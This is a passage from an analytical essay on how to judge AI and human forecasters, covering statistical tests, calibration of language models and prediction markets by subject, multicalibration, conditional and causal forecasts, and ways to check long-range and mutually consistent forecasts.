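Open tournaments are less rigorous but support the same conclusion. In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters. Ranks also depend heavily on who takes part. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one simple Metaculus bot ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54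 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, in the lower half of that group.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

The summer p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, a difference of at least 0.26 points would appear in 93.5% of such tournaments. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally good. A high p-value is easy to get in a small test. With only five questions, almost any competent bot would be "statistically indistinguishable" from the professionals.

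To show that two forecasters are practically equal, an analyst must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points either way, the spring result would narrowly pass. The summer result would fail, although its average was closer to zero, because its interval is wider. Neither would pass with a margin of 1 point. If scores varied as much as in spring, even two equally good teams would need about 1,300 questions to produce an interval narrow enough for that margin.

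One side can also do better on most questions even when the average difference in scores is near zero. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a result this lopsided would occur only about once in 100 tournaments. The averages were close because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. A user who needs one forecast might therefore still prefer the professionals.

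The same caution applies to ForecastBench, where the p-values of 0.14 to 0.16 for xAI and Google DeepMind could easily come from systems slightly worse than superforecasters. More forecasts by AI systems would not reduce the uncertainty much, because much of it comes from the small number of human forecasts.

### Accuracy without calibration

A system can be as accurate as superforecasters overall but have better discrimination and worse calibration. Someone deciding which of 100 suppliers to inspect first might prefer that system, because only the order of the risks matters. Someone who buys insurance whenever a risk exceeds 10% might do better with the superforecasters, because that decision depends on the probability itself.

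*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested calibration with KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that were settled in October and November 2025. Five models received each question and its rules, answered "yes" or "no", and stated a probability of "yes". The share of correct answers varied little, from 64% to 69%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 to 0.40. Nel concluded that accuracy and calibration are largely separate and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

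Much of the difference in ECE probably comes from a misunderstanding. A model that answers "no" should normally state a probability of "yes" below 50%. The published counts show that most of the models often did not.

| Model | Correct answers | ECE | "No" answers | Probabilities below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 0.12 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 0.28 | 204 | 42 |
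| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 0.30 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 0.30 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 0.40 | 231 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%. It was probably stating its confidence in its own answer. If so, the test counted a confident "no" as a confident "yes". The prompt encouraged this reading because it also said that if the models were 70% confident, they should be correct about 70% of the time. On that reading, GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 80%, and it was right 65% of the time. That is still serious overconfidence, but far less than an ECE of 0.40 suggests, and it doesn't show that reasoning harms calibration.

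Claude's figures look sound, and they show how much miscalibration can worsen a forecaster's score. Murphy's decomposition of the published groups of forecasts gives a calibration error of 0.020, discrimination of 0.034 and uncertainty of 0.241, for a Brier score of 0.227. Miscalibration cancelled more than half of what Claude gained by telling likely events from unlikely ones. Claude improved on the base rate by only 6%, and perfect calibration would have raised this to about 14%. Chance inflates the estimated calibration error somewhat, because each group had only about 30 forecasts. But Claude's 20 highest probabilities averaged 95%, and only 14 of those events happened.

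More accurate systems have also been miscalibrated. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave forecasts 8 to 13 percentage points too high on average. An error of that size alone adds 0.006 to 0.017 to a Brier score. All of these models are about a year old, so the figures may not describe the current leaders. But a claim to match the best human forecasters in overall accuracy doesn't show whether the leaders have fixed their miscalibration.

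### Applying the result to another question

Suppose a food company wants to know the chance that a certain government will ban grain exports within two years. The July result is relevant because it shows the best systems can research many subjects and produce probabilities about as accurate, on average, as those of a few superforecasters working alone. That is a good reason to use one of these systems for a question that closely resembles those in the benchmark.

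But the company's question probably has no market price. Without market prices, the institute's baseline models scored about 16 index points lower on market questions. The leading systems have tools those models lacked and would probably lose less, but we can't tell how much less from scores they earned with prices. The company's question also has a different time horizon. According to Good Judgment, the ForecastBench questions settled so far are mostly short-range, and FutureEval's spring questions were all settled within about five months.

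An average over many subjects may also be a poor guide to one of them. In the Polymarket study, Li and colleagues found that, among subjects with at least 20 questions, the Brier score of Claude Opus 4.1 ranged from 0.102 on geopolitics to 0.205 on sports. The later Opus 4.6 scored only 0.009 worse overall, but its score on geopolitics was 0.229, more than twice the older model's. Scores vary between subjects partly because some events are easier to predict, but that can't explain the difference between two models on the same questions. The study had only 34 questions on geopolitics, too few to choose a model by. To judge a forecast about an export ban, the company would need the system's record on many comparable political questions, made without market prices and at least a year or two ahead.

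## Does calibration in one subject carry over to another?

A forecaster can look well calibrated overall while being poorly calibrated in each subject. Suppose a forecaster gives 300 events a 70% chance, and 211 of them happen, which is almost exactly 70%. Of these events, 100 are political, and 83 of those happen. The other 200 concern the weather, and 128 of those happen, or 64%. The forecasts are 13 points too low for politics and 6 points too high for the weather, but the errors nearly cancel in the pooled figure because there are twice as many weather events.

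This record is imaginary, but the frequencies of 83% and 64% come from estimates for real prediction markets.

### The same price in different subjects

Le analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. For the main analysis, Le sorted the Kalshi trades by six subjects, nine ranges of time left until the contract closed (from under an hour to over a month) and four ranges of trade size (from a single contract to more than 100). Each of the 216 combinations has its own calibration slope and intercept. The table shows some of the slopes for all trade sizes combined. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme.

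| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

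Political prices were too close to 50% at nearly every horizon. Weather prices were too far from 50% in the last two days and too close to it before that. Sports prices were nearly calibrated in the final week, but much too close to 50% more than a month ahead.

For example, a price of 70 cents has log odds of 0.85. Multiplying by the slope for politics a week before the contract closes gives 0.85 × 1.83 = 1.55, or a probability of about 83%. The slope for weather in the last hour gives 0.85 × 0.69 = 0.58, or about 64%. Both figures leave out the intercepts, which average almost zero for politics but −0.15 for weather. Including the weather average would lower the 64% to about 61%.

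The 83% also depends on how the trades are weighted. Le weights each trade by its number of contracts, so a trade of 1,000 contracts counts 1,000 times. Counting every trade once would lower the political slope at two days to a week by 0.54, to about 1.29, and a price of 70 cents would mean about 75%. The weighting matters because prices in large political trades erred further toward 50 cents. Their slope was 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Applying the 83% figure to a price from a small trade would probably overcorrect it.

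Comparing Brier scores would not have revealed the problem with political prices. Political prices had the best score of the six subjects, 0.119, because their discrimination was by far the highest. But their expected calibration error (ECE) was also the highest, at 0.117, while the other subjects' ranged from 0.007 to 0.022. Even the ECE for a single subject can hide opposite errors. For weather it was only 0.016, although the slopes for different horizons ranged from 0.69 to 1.37.

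Le suggests that weather traders overreact to new forecasts and that strong convictions on both sides keep prices in political markets near the middle. The data can't confirm either explanation.

### How far the pattern holds

Polymarket provides a partial check. Le left out its two shortest horizons because recorded trade times are off by about three hours. Across the other seven, the average slope for politics was 1.45, compared with 1.61 on Kalshi, so political prices were too cautious on both exchanges. For sports and crypto, the slope was 1.06, compared with 1.15 and 1.12 on Kalshi. The weather result is based only on Kalshi, because Polymarket had hardly any weather contracts. The effect of trade size was smaller on Polymarket and could have been due to chance.

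A correction estimated on Kalshi or Polymarket may still fail on the other exchange. More than a month ahead, the calibration slope for political markets was 1.73 on Kalshi and 1.08 on Polymarket. A price of 70 cents would therefore mean a probability of about 81% on Kalshi and 71% on Polymarket.

A subject's slope also depends on the mix of contracts within it. Between one and three hours before closing, the slope for politics on Kalshi was 0.93. Le concludes that this apparent brief overconfidence reflects the mix of contracts and not a real change in how political markets behave. Contracts on the Trump administration made up 63% of those trades and had a slope of 1.08, while contracts on the Electoral College had a slope of 1.81. The average fell below 1 partly because of contracts on the outgoing Biden administration, which made up 3.6% of the trades and had a slope of −0.14, meaning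 that events with higher prices happened less often.

A similar effect may explain part of the horizon pattern, since the contracts that trade a month ahead often differ from those that trade in the last hour. Le therefore looked at 2,859 contracts that traded at each of four broad horizons. Political prices were still too cautious at every horizon, with slopes between 1.24 and 1.63. The slopes for crypto and weather became erratic, so their changes with horizon may come from the kinds of contract on offer.

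The number of trades makes all these estimates look more precise than they are. Kalshi's almost five million political trades come from only about 850 events, and allowing for this made the errors about 50 times larger. Le then found that roughly half of the variation in slopes across the grid was noise. Politics was still clearly above the average slope, and weather was clearly below it.

Le also tested whether the pattern could predict slopes it had not been fitted to. A model that adds up the effects of subject, horizon and trade size, and lets the last two differ by subject, accounted for 87% of the variation in slopes. When Le removed one cell at a time and predicted it from the rest, the figure was still 71.5%. But when Le removed a whole subject and predicted its slopes from the other five, the predictions were poor.

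### Multicalibration

A forecaster is calibrated within a subgroup if about 70% of the subgroup's events with a 70% forecast happen, and the same holds for other probabilities. Dawid's test, described at the start, allows a tester to pick any subgroup using information available in advance. No finite record can pass or fail a test on every possible subgroup, so Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, proposed a more limited goal. The analyst first lists the groups that matter, which may overlap. Forecasts are multicalibrated if, for every group on the list and every stated probability v,

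|average outcome − v| ≤ α,

where the average covers the group's events with forecast v, and α is a tolerance such as five percentage points. The definition makes an exception for very small sets of events. The original concern was fairness, since a model that predicts illness or loan defaults can be calibrated for the whole population and badly wrong for a minority.

Their algorithm can start from any set of forecasts:

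1. Sort the forecasts into bins of similar probability.
2. Look for a group and a bin in which the average outcome differs from the average forecast by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift those forecasts by the size of the gap.
4. Search all the groups again, because a correction for one may have upset another that overlaps with it. Stop when no gap exceeds the tolerance.

In the imaginary record, the algorithm would raise the political forecasts to 83% and lower the weather forecasts to 64%. The Brier score would improve from 0.209 to 0.201.

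The search has to end because each correction lowers the Brier score by the square of the gap times the share of forecasts it changes. Suppose the score starts at 0.25, and the algorithm corrects only gaps above five points that affect at least 1% of the forecasts. Each correction then lowers the score by at least 0.05² × 0.01 = 0.000025. The score can't go below zero, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections. Because each correction lowers the score, calibrating the groups does not reduce overall accuracy, provided the gaps are real. In a small sample, many gaps are due to chance, and correcting those makes future forecasts worse, so the analyst should check the result on new questions.

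The amount of data needed is the main obstacle for AI forecasters. Six subjects, four horizons and five levels of probability make 120 combinations. The 1,499 automatically generated questions of Bosse and colleagues would provide about 12 for each combination if spread evenly, but detecting a ten-point error in forecasts of 80% takes about 110 questions. Overlapping groups can share questions, so having more groups is not necessarily a problem, but each group must contain enough questions.

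One compromise is to base the correction for a small group partly on the whole record. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji did this in *When Do Language Models Add Value* (2026), where they combined language models' forecasts with existing forecasts from nine sources, including markets, crowds and statistical models. They estimated one set of weights for all sources and a separate set for each source. For a source with n settled questions, the source's own weights counted for n/(n + 50) of the final weights, which is half at 50 questions and 80% at 200. Adjusting the weights to the source improved the Brier score from 0.0743 to 0.0732 on 4,974 questions, a small but statistically clear gain.

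Multicalibration protects a user whose mix of questions changes. If forecasts are calibrated separately for politics and sports, they stay calibrated for someone who asks only about politics, as long as new political questions resemble the earlier ones. It gives no guarantee for a group that was not included in the calibration. An analyst can extend the result to a new subject only by assuming that the subject resembles an old one, and Le's failed predictions for whole subjects show how risky that assumption can be.

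### AI forecasters by subject

Published tests of AI forecasters rarely report calibration by subject. Li and colleagues report Brier scores by subject in their Polymarket study, but those scores don't measure calibration alone.

Tiwari and colleagues break down their results by source. They tested four open-weight models without search, and the best had a Brier score of 0.095, worse than the 0.076 for the existing forecasts after recalibration. Adding the models' forecasts still improved the score by 0.0048 on INFER, a crowd forecasting platform, and by 0.0037 on the prediction market Manifold. On Polymarket the improvement was 0.0004, which could easily be chance. The models' weight in the combined forecast was about 0.20 on the questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 on those with the most. How much a model helps can therefore depend on the source it is combined with, but these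 are differences in accuracy, and they don't show whether a 70% forecast from a current system means the same in finance as in politics.

Alexander guessed in July that AI forecasters were very slightly better than the best human forecasters on finance questions and very slightly worse on everything else. His guess is also about accuracy rather than calibration, and it relies mostly on a few tournaments.

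Some questions fall outside every subject in which a forecasting system has a track record. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The system from FutureSearch gave 1%, and one from another company, Preseen, gave 2.2%. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the forecasts are right, since such systems draw on many of the same sources and may miss the same things. Alexander, whose allies are working for such a treaty, dismissed the answers as outside the range of questions that these systems are good at, but admitted that this was "a bad look". The objection may be correct, but it would be more convincing if Alexander had decided which questions the systems' records cover before seeing the forecasts.

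### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks for the chance of one event if another happens, such as a recession if the opposition wins the next election. These questions are useful for making decisions, and several companies now sell AI forecasts for them. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the questions. FRI's experts were preparing a new test in November 2026 and thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions.

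Checking calibration takes longer for conditional forecasts, because a question counts only if its condition comes true. If the conditions have a 10% chance on average, an analyst who needs 110 settled questions has to ask roughly 1,100 questions.

A consistency check can be done before the outcomes are known. Suppose a system gives the opposition a 60% chance of winning, and puts the chance of a recession at 53% if the opposition wins and 33% if it loses. The overall chance of a recession must be 0.6 × 53% + 0.4 × 33%, or 45%. If the system gives 30% when asked directly, at least one of its forecasts is wrong. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the forecasts are right, because consistent forecasts can all be wrong.

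### Causal questions

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a decision-maker's question. For example, a voter may want to know whether an opposition victory would cause a recession. But a weak economy can both help the opposition win and lead to a recession the following year, so a recession can be more likely after an opposition victory even if the victory doesn't cause it.

In a hypothetical set of 100 elections, half are held when the economy is weak. The opposition wins 40 of the 50 elections in a weak economy and 20 of the 50 in a strong one. Whoever wins, a recession follows in 70% of the weak cases and 20% of the strong ones. After the 60 opposition victories there are 28 + 4 = 32 recessions, or 53%. After the 40 defeats there are 7 + 6 = 13, or 33%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore state a much higher chance of recession if the opposition wins, although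 the election result has no effect on whether a recession follows.

The solution is to compare the election results under the same economic conditions. If the economy is weak, the chance of a recession is 70% after either result, and if it is strong, 20%. Alexander points out that an AI forecaster could do this for many background facts at once. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out an important common cause. It can also fail if it holds fixed something that the election would change, such as the new government's budget.

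A live test can't settle such a question, because nobody observes the same country after both a victory and a defeat. FRI is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see its effect. They can then compare how well AI systems answer ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same games. Alexander thinks the differences in performance between the three types might be similar in the real world. This assumes that results carry over from one subject to another, so the game provides stronger evidence of a weakness than of its absence.

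### Forecasts of AI progress

In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for these seven mathematical problems in 2000. In September, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, on the Navier-Stokes equations. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

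The forecasters may have been unlucky. Events with a true 5% chance happen one time in twenty, and people naturally talk about the ones that happen. The proof is a single outcome, so it is limited evidence against their 5% forecast, though it was six times as likely under a rival forecast of 30%.

The other reading is that forecasters consistently underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress:

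- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July.
- Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time. It could do so by April.
- Todd predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score was 94% by September.
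- In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI solving a problem of the Millennium kind was about 2054.

Nearly all these misses were in the same direction, which bad luck on a single question can't explain. But they are not independent, because faster AI progress raises test scores, revenue and the chance of a proof together. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, and that Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the faster and slower trends. Other forecasters who allowed for a slowdown could also have been wrong on all these questions at once. Todd also chose which forecasts to include. Alexander's claim that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year is better evidence of a systematic error, although some experts dispute that there is a problem.

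Systematic underestimation is the more likely explanation, at least for forecasts of what AI can do. Forecasts of its wider effects have been more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment so far, and acknowledges that a personal forecast of $225 billion in revenue may prove too high. Raising every forecast about AI would therefore correct some errors and create others.

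A question's wording can also make a forecast look wrong when it isn't. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a similar question, on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. A solution counted only if the Clay Institute accepted it, which can't happen until two years after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The proof of November 2026 doesn't make the 2% wrong, because the institute can't accept it before late 2028. The 5% forecast presumably used looser terms, since under the Clay rule a solution accepted in 2026 would have had to be published by 2024.

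Todd's comparison also shows that a forecaster's record in one subject may be a poor guide to their reliability in another. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, but underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) describes the reverse pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario published in 2021. Most of its technical forecasts about AI held up, while most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. This is one scenario by one author, but Nardo's explanation is plausible. Extending a steady trend worked well for AI capabilities, and politics offers few such trends.

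## How can long-range forecasts be checked?

Nobody can score a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed, and by then the developer will have replaced the AI system that made it. Backtesting on the past ten years doesn't help, because it would require a model with no information about those years. The evidence on long-range forecasting therefore comes from forecasts that people made long enough ago to be scored now.

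### What old forecasts show

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reviews past forecasts of ten years or more. Its main conclusion is that it is hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to be judged right or wrong. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. One from 1967 put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the true figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

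Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which rules out any test of calibration. Few exercises compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as continuing the current trend, to show how hard the questions were. The tournaments that identified superforecasters don't provide the missing evidence, because most of their questions had horizons of one to six months.

The best direct evidence comes from a small side project of Tetlock's. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The table compares the Brier scores of specialists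 in each subject with those of other forecasters.

| Subject | Horizon | Share that happened | Always stating that share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
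| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores get worse with horizon, partly because more of the events happen in 25 years than in 5, which brings the base rate closer to 50% and makes the outcomes more uncertain. The skill score allows for this. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still improved on the base rate by about half, and the non-specialists by about a fifth. On borders, the improvement fell from about a third at 5 and 10 years to about an eighth at 25, and specialists had no advantage. The base rate is also a hard reference to beat here, because nobody knew it in advance.

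Some people can therefore forecast some political events 25 years ahead, but the evidence is thin. The 25-year nuclear results include five positive outcomes, from only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could state only multiples of 10%, so they had to round a 3% chance to zero, and 65% of all forecasts were zero. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, attributes the good results to a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

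The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022, some about risks as far ahead as 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so it tests horizons of only about three years. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

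The errors also went in different directions. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

### Weather as a measured case

Weather forecasters can measure how accuracy changes with horizon, because even a five-day forecast can be checked within a week. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts for 2025. For Atlantic storms, the average error in the predicted position rose from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at five days.

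The center's skill score measures how much its forecasts improve on a simple model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the state of the atmosphere. This improvement rose from 52% at 12 hours to 72% at two days. The simple model is harder to beat at 12 hours because a storm's current motion is a good guide to its position that soon. Forecasts can therefore become less accurate at longer range while becoming more useful compared with the simple model.

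Average errors vary from year to year with the types of storm, so the National Hurricane Center uses five years of errors to describe its current accuracy, as its *Forecast Verification* explains. On its maps, the circle around each predicted position is large enough to have contained two thirds of the errors at that horizon over the previous five years. Users can see from the sizes of the circles how much less certain the later positions are.

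AI has recently made storm forecasts more accurate across lead times. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's model forecasts tropical storms three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. Progress of that size had previously taken about a decade. The comparison was a backtest on storms from 2023 and 2024. Cangialosi and colleagues also evaluated live forecasts from the 2025 Atlantic season, and found that DeepMind's forecasts of storm positions were slightly better than the National Hurricane Center's official ones up to three days ahead.

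We can't use this curve to estimate how accuracy declines in politics or technology. Weather forecasts get worse largely because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow over time. The same physical laws govern that growth in every storm, so past errors are a good guide to future ones. Governments and companies, by contrast, change their goals and react to one another, sometimes because of a forecast. The decline also varies by subject, as the nuclear and border forecasts show, and Le found the same for the effect of horizon on market calibration. A political curve would also rest on far fewer cases. The Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 alone, and its long-term average is about 325 a year.

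### Scoring the steps along the way

One substitute for waiting is to score what should happen earlier if a long-range forecast is right. Suppose a system gives each of 100 unrelated events a 40% chance of happening within ten years. If the chance of an event is f in every year, its chance over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T,

so 40% over ten years means about 5% a year. About five of the events should happen in the first year. If 15 do, the ten-year forecasts are probably too low. But the risk may not be constant. A power station that takes eight years to build can't open in the first year, however likely it is to open within ten. The system should therefore state its one-year forecasts separately, before the results are known.

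Analysts can also score forecasts of the events leading up to the outcome. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both gave an 18% chance that North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. The first thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 90% chance of getting the weapons. The second gave it a 90% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 20% chance of getting them. By 2005 the regime had survived, which would have made the second forecaster look much better. A year later, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, and the first forecaster turned out to have been right about the more important step. Scoring each step shows where each forecaster went wrong, but a score taken before the later steps are resolved can favour the wrong forecaster.

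The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. One group gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other gave 0.12%. They searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening this century, sees a 30% chance of a warning sign by 2030, and would raise the forecast to 40% if the sign appeared. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower it to about 11% if the sign doesn't appear, because 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 11.4% = 20%. In 2030, an analyst can score the 30%. But the 40% and the 11% depend on what the sign implies about the rest of the century, so they remain untested. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive".

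Trusting the long-range views of people with good short-range records is simpler, but it would not have settled the disagreements in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 settled questions and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters did not consistently favour either side. Short-range skill may still help over long horizons, but the tournament can't yet show whether it does, because nobody knows whose long-range views are right. The next group of questions settles in 2030.

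### Extrapolating from shorter horizons

If a system has been scored at several horizons, an analyst can fit a curve to the scores and extend it. Tetlock and colleagues did this with their results for 5, 10 and 25 years, using the formula

Brier score after t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)),

where α is the time at which the score reaches 0.5 and β controls how steeply it rises. According to the fitted curves, the nuclear specialists would still beat a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, after 100 years. The border forecasters would do no better than that soon after 50 years.

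These projections depend on only three horizons. If the border curve is drawn through only the rounded scores for 5 and 25 years, it doesn't reach 0.25 until almost 70 years. The formula is also questionable, because the curve eventually approaches 1, the score of a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong. Forecasters who recognized they knew little about the distant future would stay close to the base rate, and their scores would level off at 0.25 or lower.

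Whether the forecasts were too high or too low depended on the subject, as in prediction markets. At 25 years, the nuclear forecasts were six percentage points too high on average, while the border forecasts were three points too low.

Extrapolating from short-range to long-range accuracy can fail even in weather forecasting. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, reports its errors for storms in the north-west Pacific in *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*. At three days, the average error was 156 kilometres, compared with 191 over the previous five years. At seven days, it was 871 kilometres, much worse than the 661 of the earlier period. An analyst who had only the three-day results would have expected the seven-day forecasts to be better than usual too.

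### Checking whether forecasts contradict each other

Consistency checks, like the one applied to recession forecasts in the previous section, work at any horizon. If a system gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election, at least one forecast must be wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). A language model turns each question into a group of logically related questions, which the forecaster answers separately.

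The arbitrage measure of how serious a contradiction is equals the largest total gain that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The trader may replace a forecast f with a new probability p, and gains ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it does not.

In the election example, the trader's best choice is to move both forecasts from 60% to 50%. Assuming one of the two parties wins, the trader loses ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 on the winner and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the loser, for a guaranteed profit of 0.041. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failing a check. The same gap counts as more serious near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but give a profit of 0.057.

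The forecasters were eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run with different prompts. The questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles. The table shows the correlation between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score across these forecasters. A positive value means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. P(B given A) is the probability of B if A happens.

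| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording A does not change P(A) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
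| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

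The correlation of 0.92 is high, but it is the best of 20 results from a small set of forecasters. Luck is a less likely explanation for the two conditional checks, which did well on both sets of questions. However, better models may do better at everything. Errors on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, not far below the combined results for consistency. All the questions also settled within a few months, so the study doesn't show that consistency predicts accuracy ten years ahead.

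The consequence check is especially useful for long-range forecasts. An event that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2045, so its probability can't be lower for the later date. A stricter check assumes that the risk stays constant, so a 20% chance over 5 years becomes 67% over 25. Most of the forecasters in Tetlock's study who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than constant risk implies. That suggests they underestimated how risk accumulates, but their forecasts aren't contradictory, since they may have expected the risk to fall.

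Forecasts can pass consistency checks and still be badly wrong, because the checks compare forecasts only with one another. In the election example, changing both forecasts from 60% to 50% improves the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25, whoever wins. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are just as consistent, but they score 0.01 if the favourite wins and 0.81 if it loses. Making forecasts consistent can remove the small, guaranteed error, but it can't identify the winner. A forecaster with one false belief, such as that a stable government is about to collapse, may apply it consistently to hundreds of questions.

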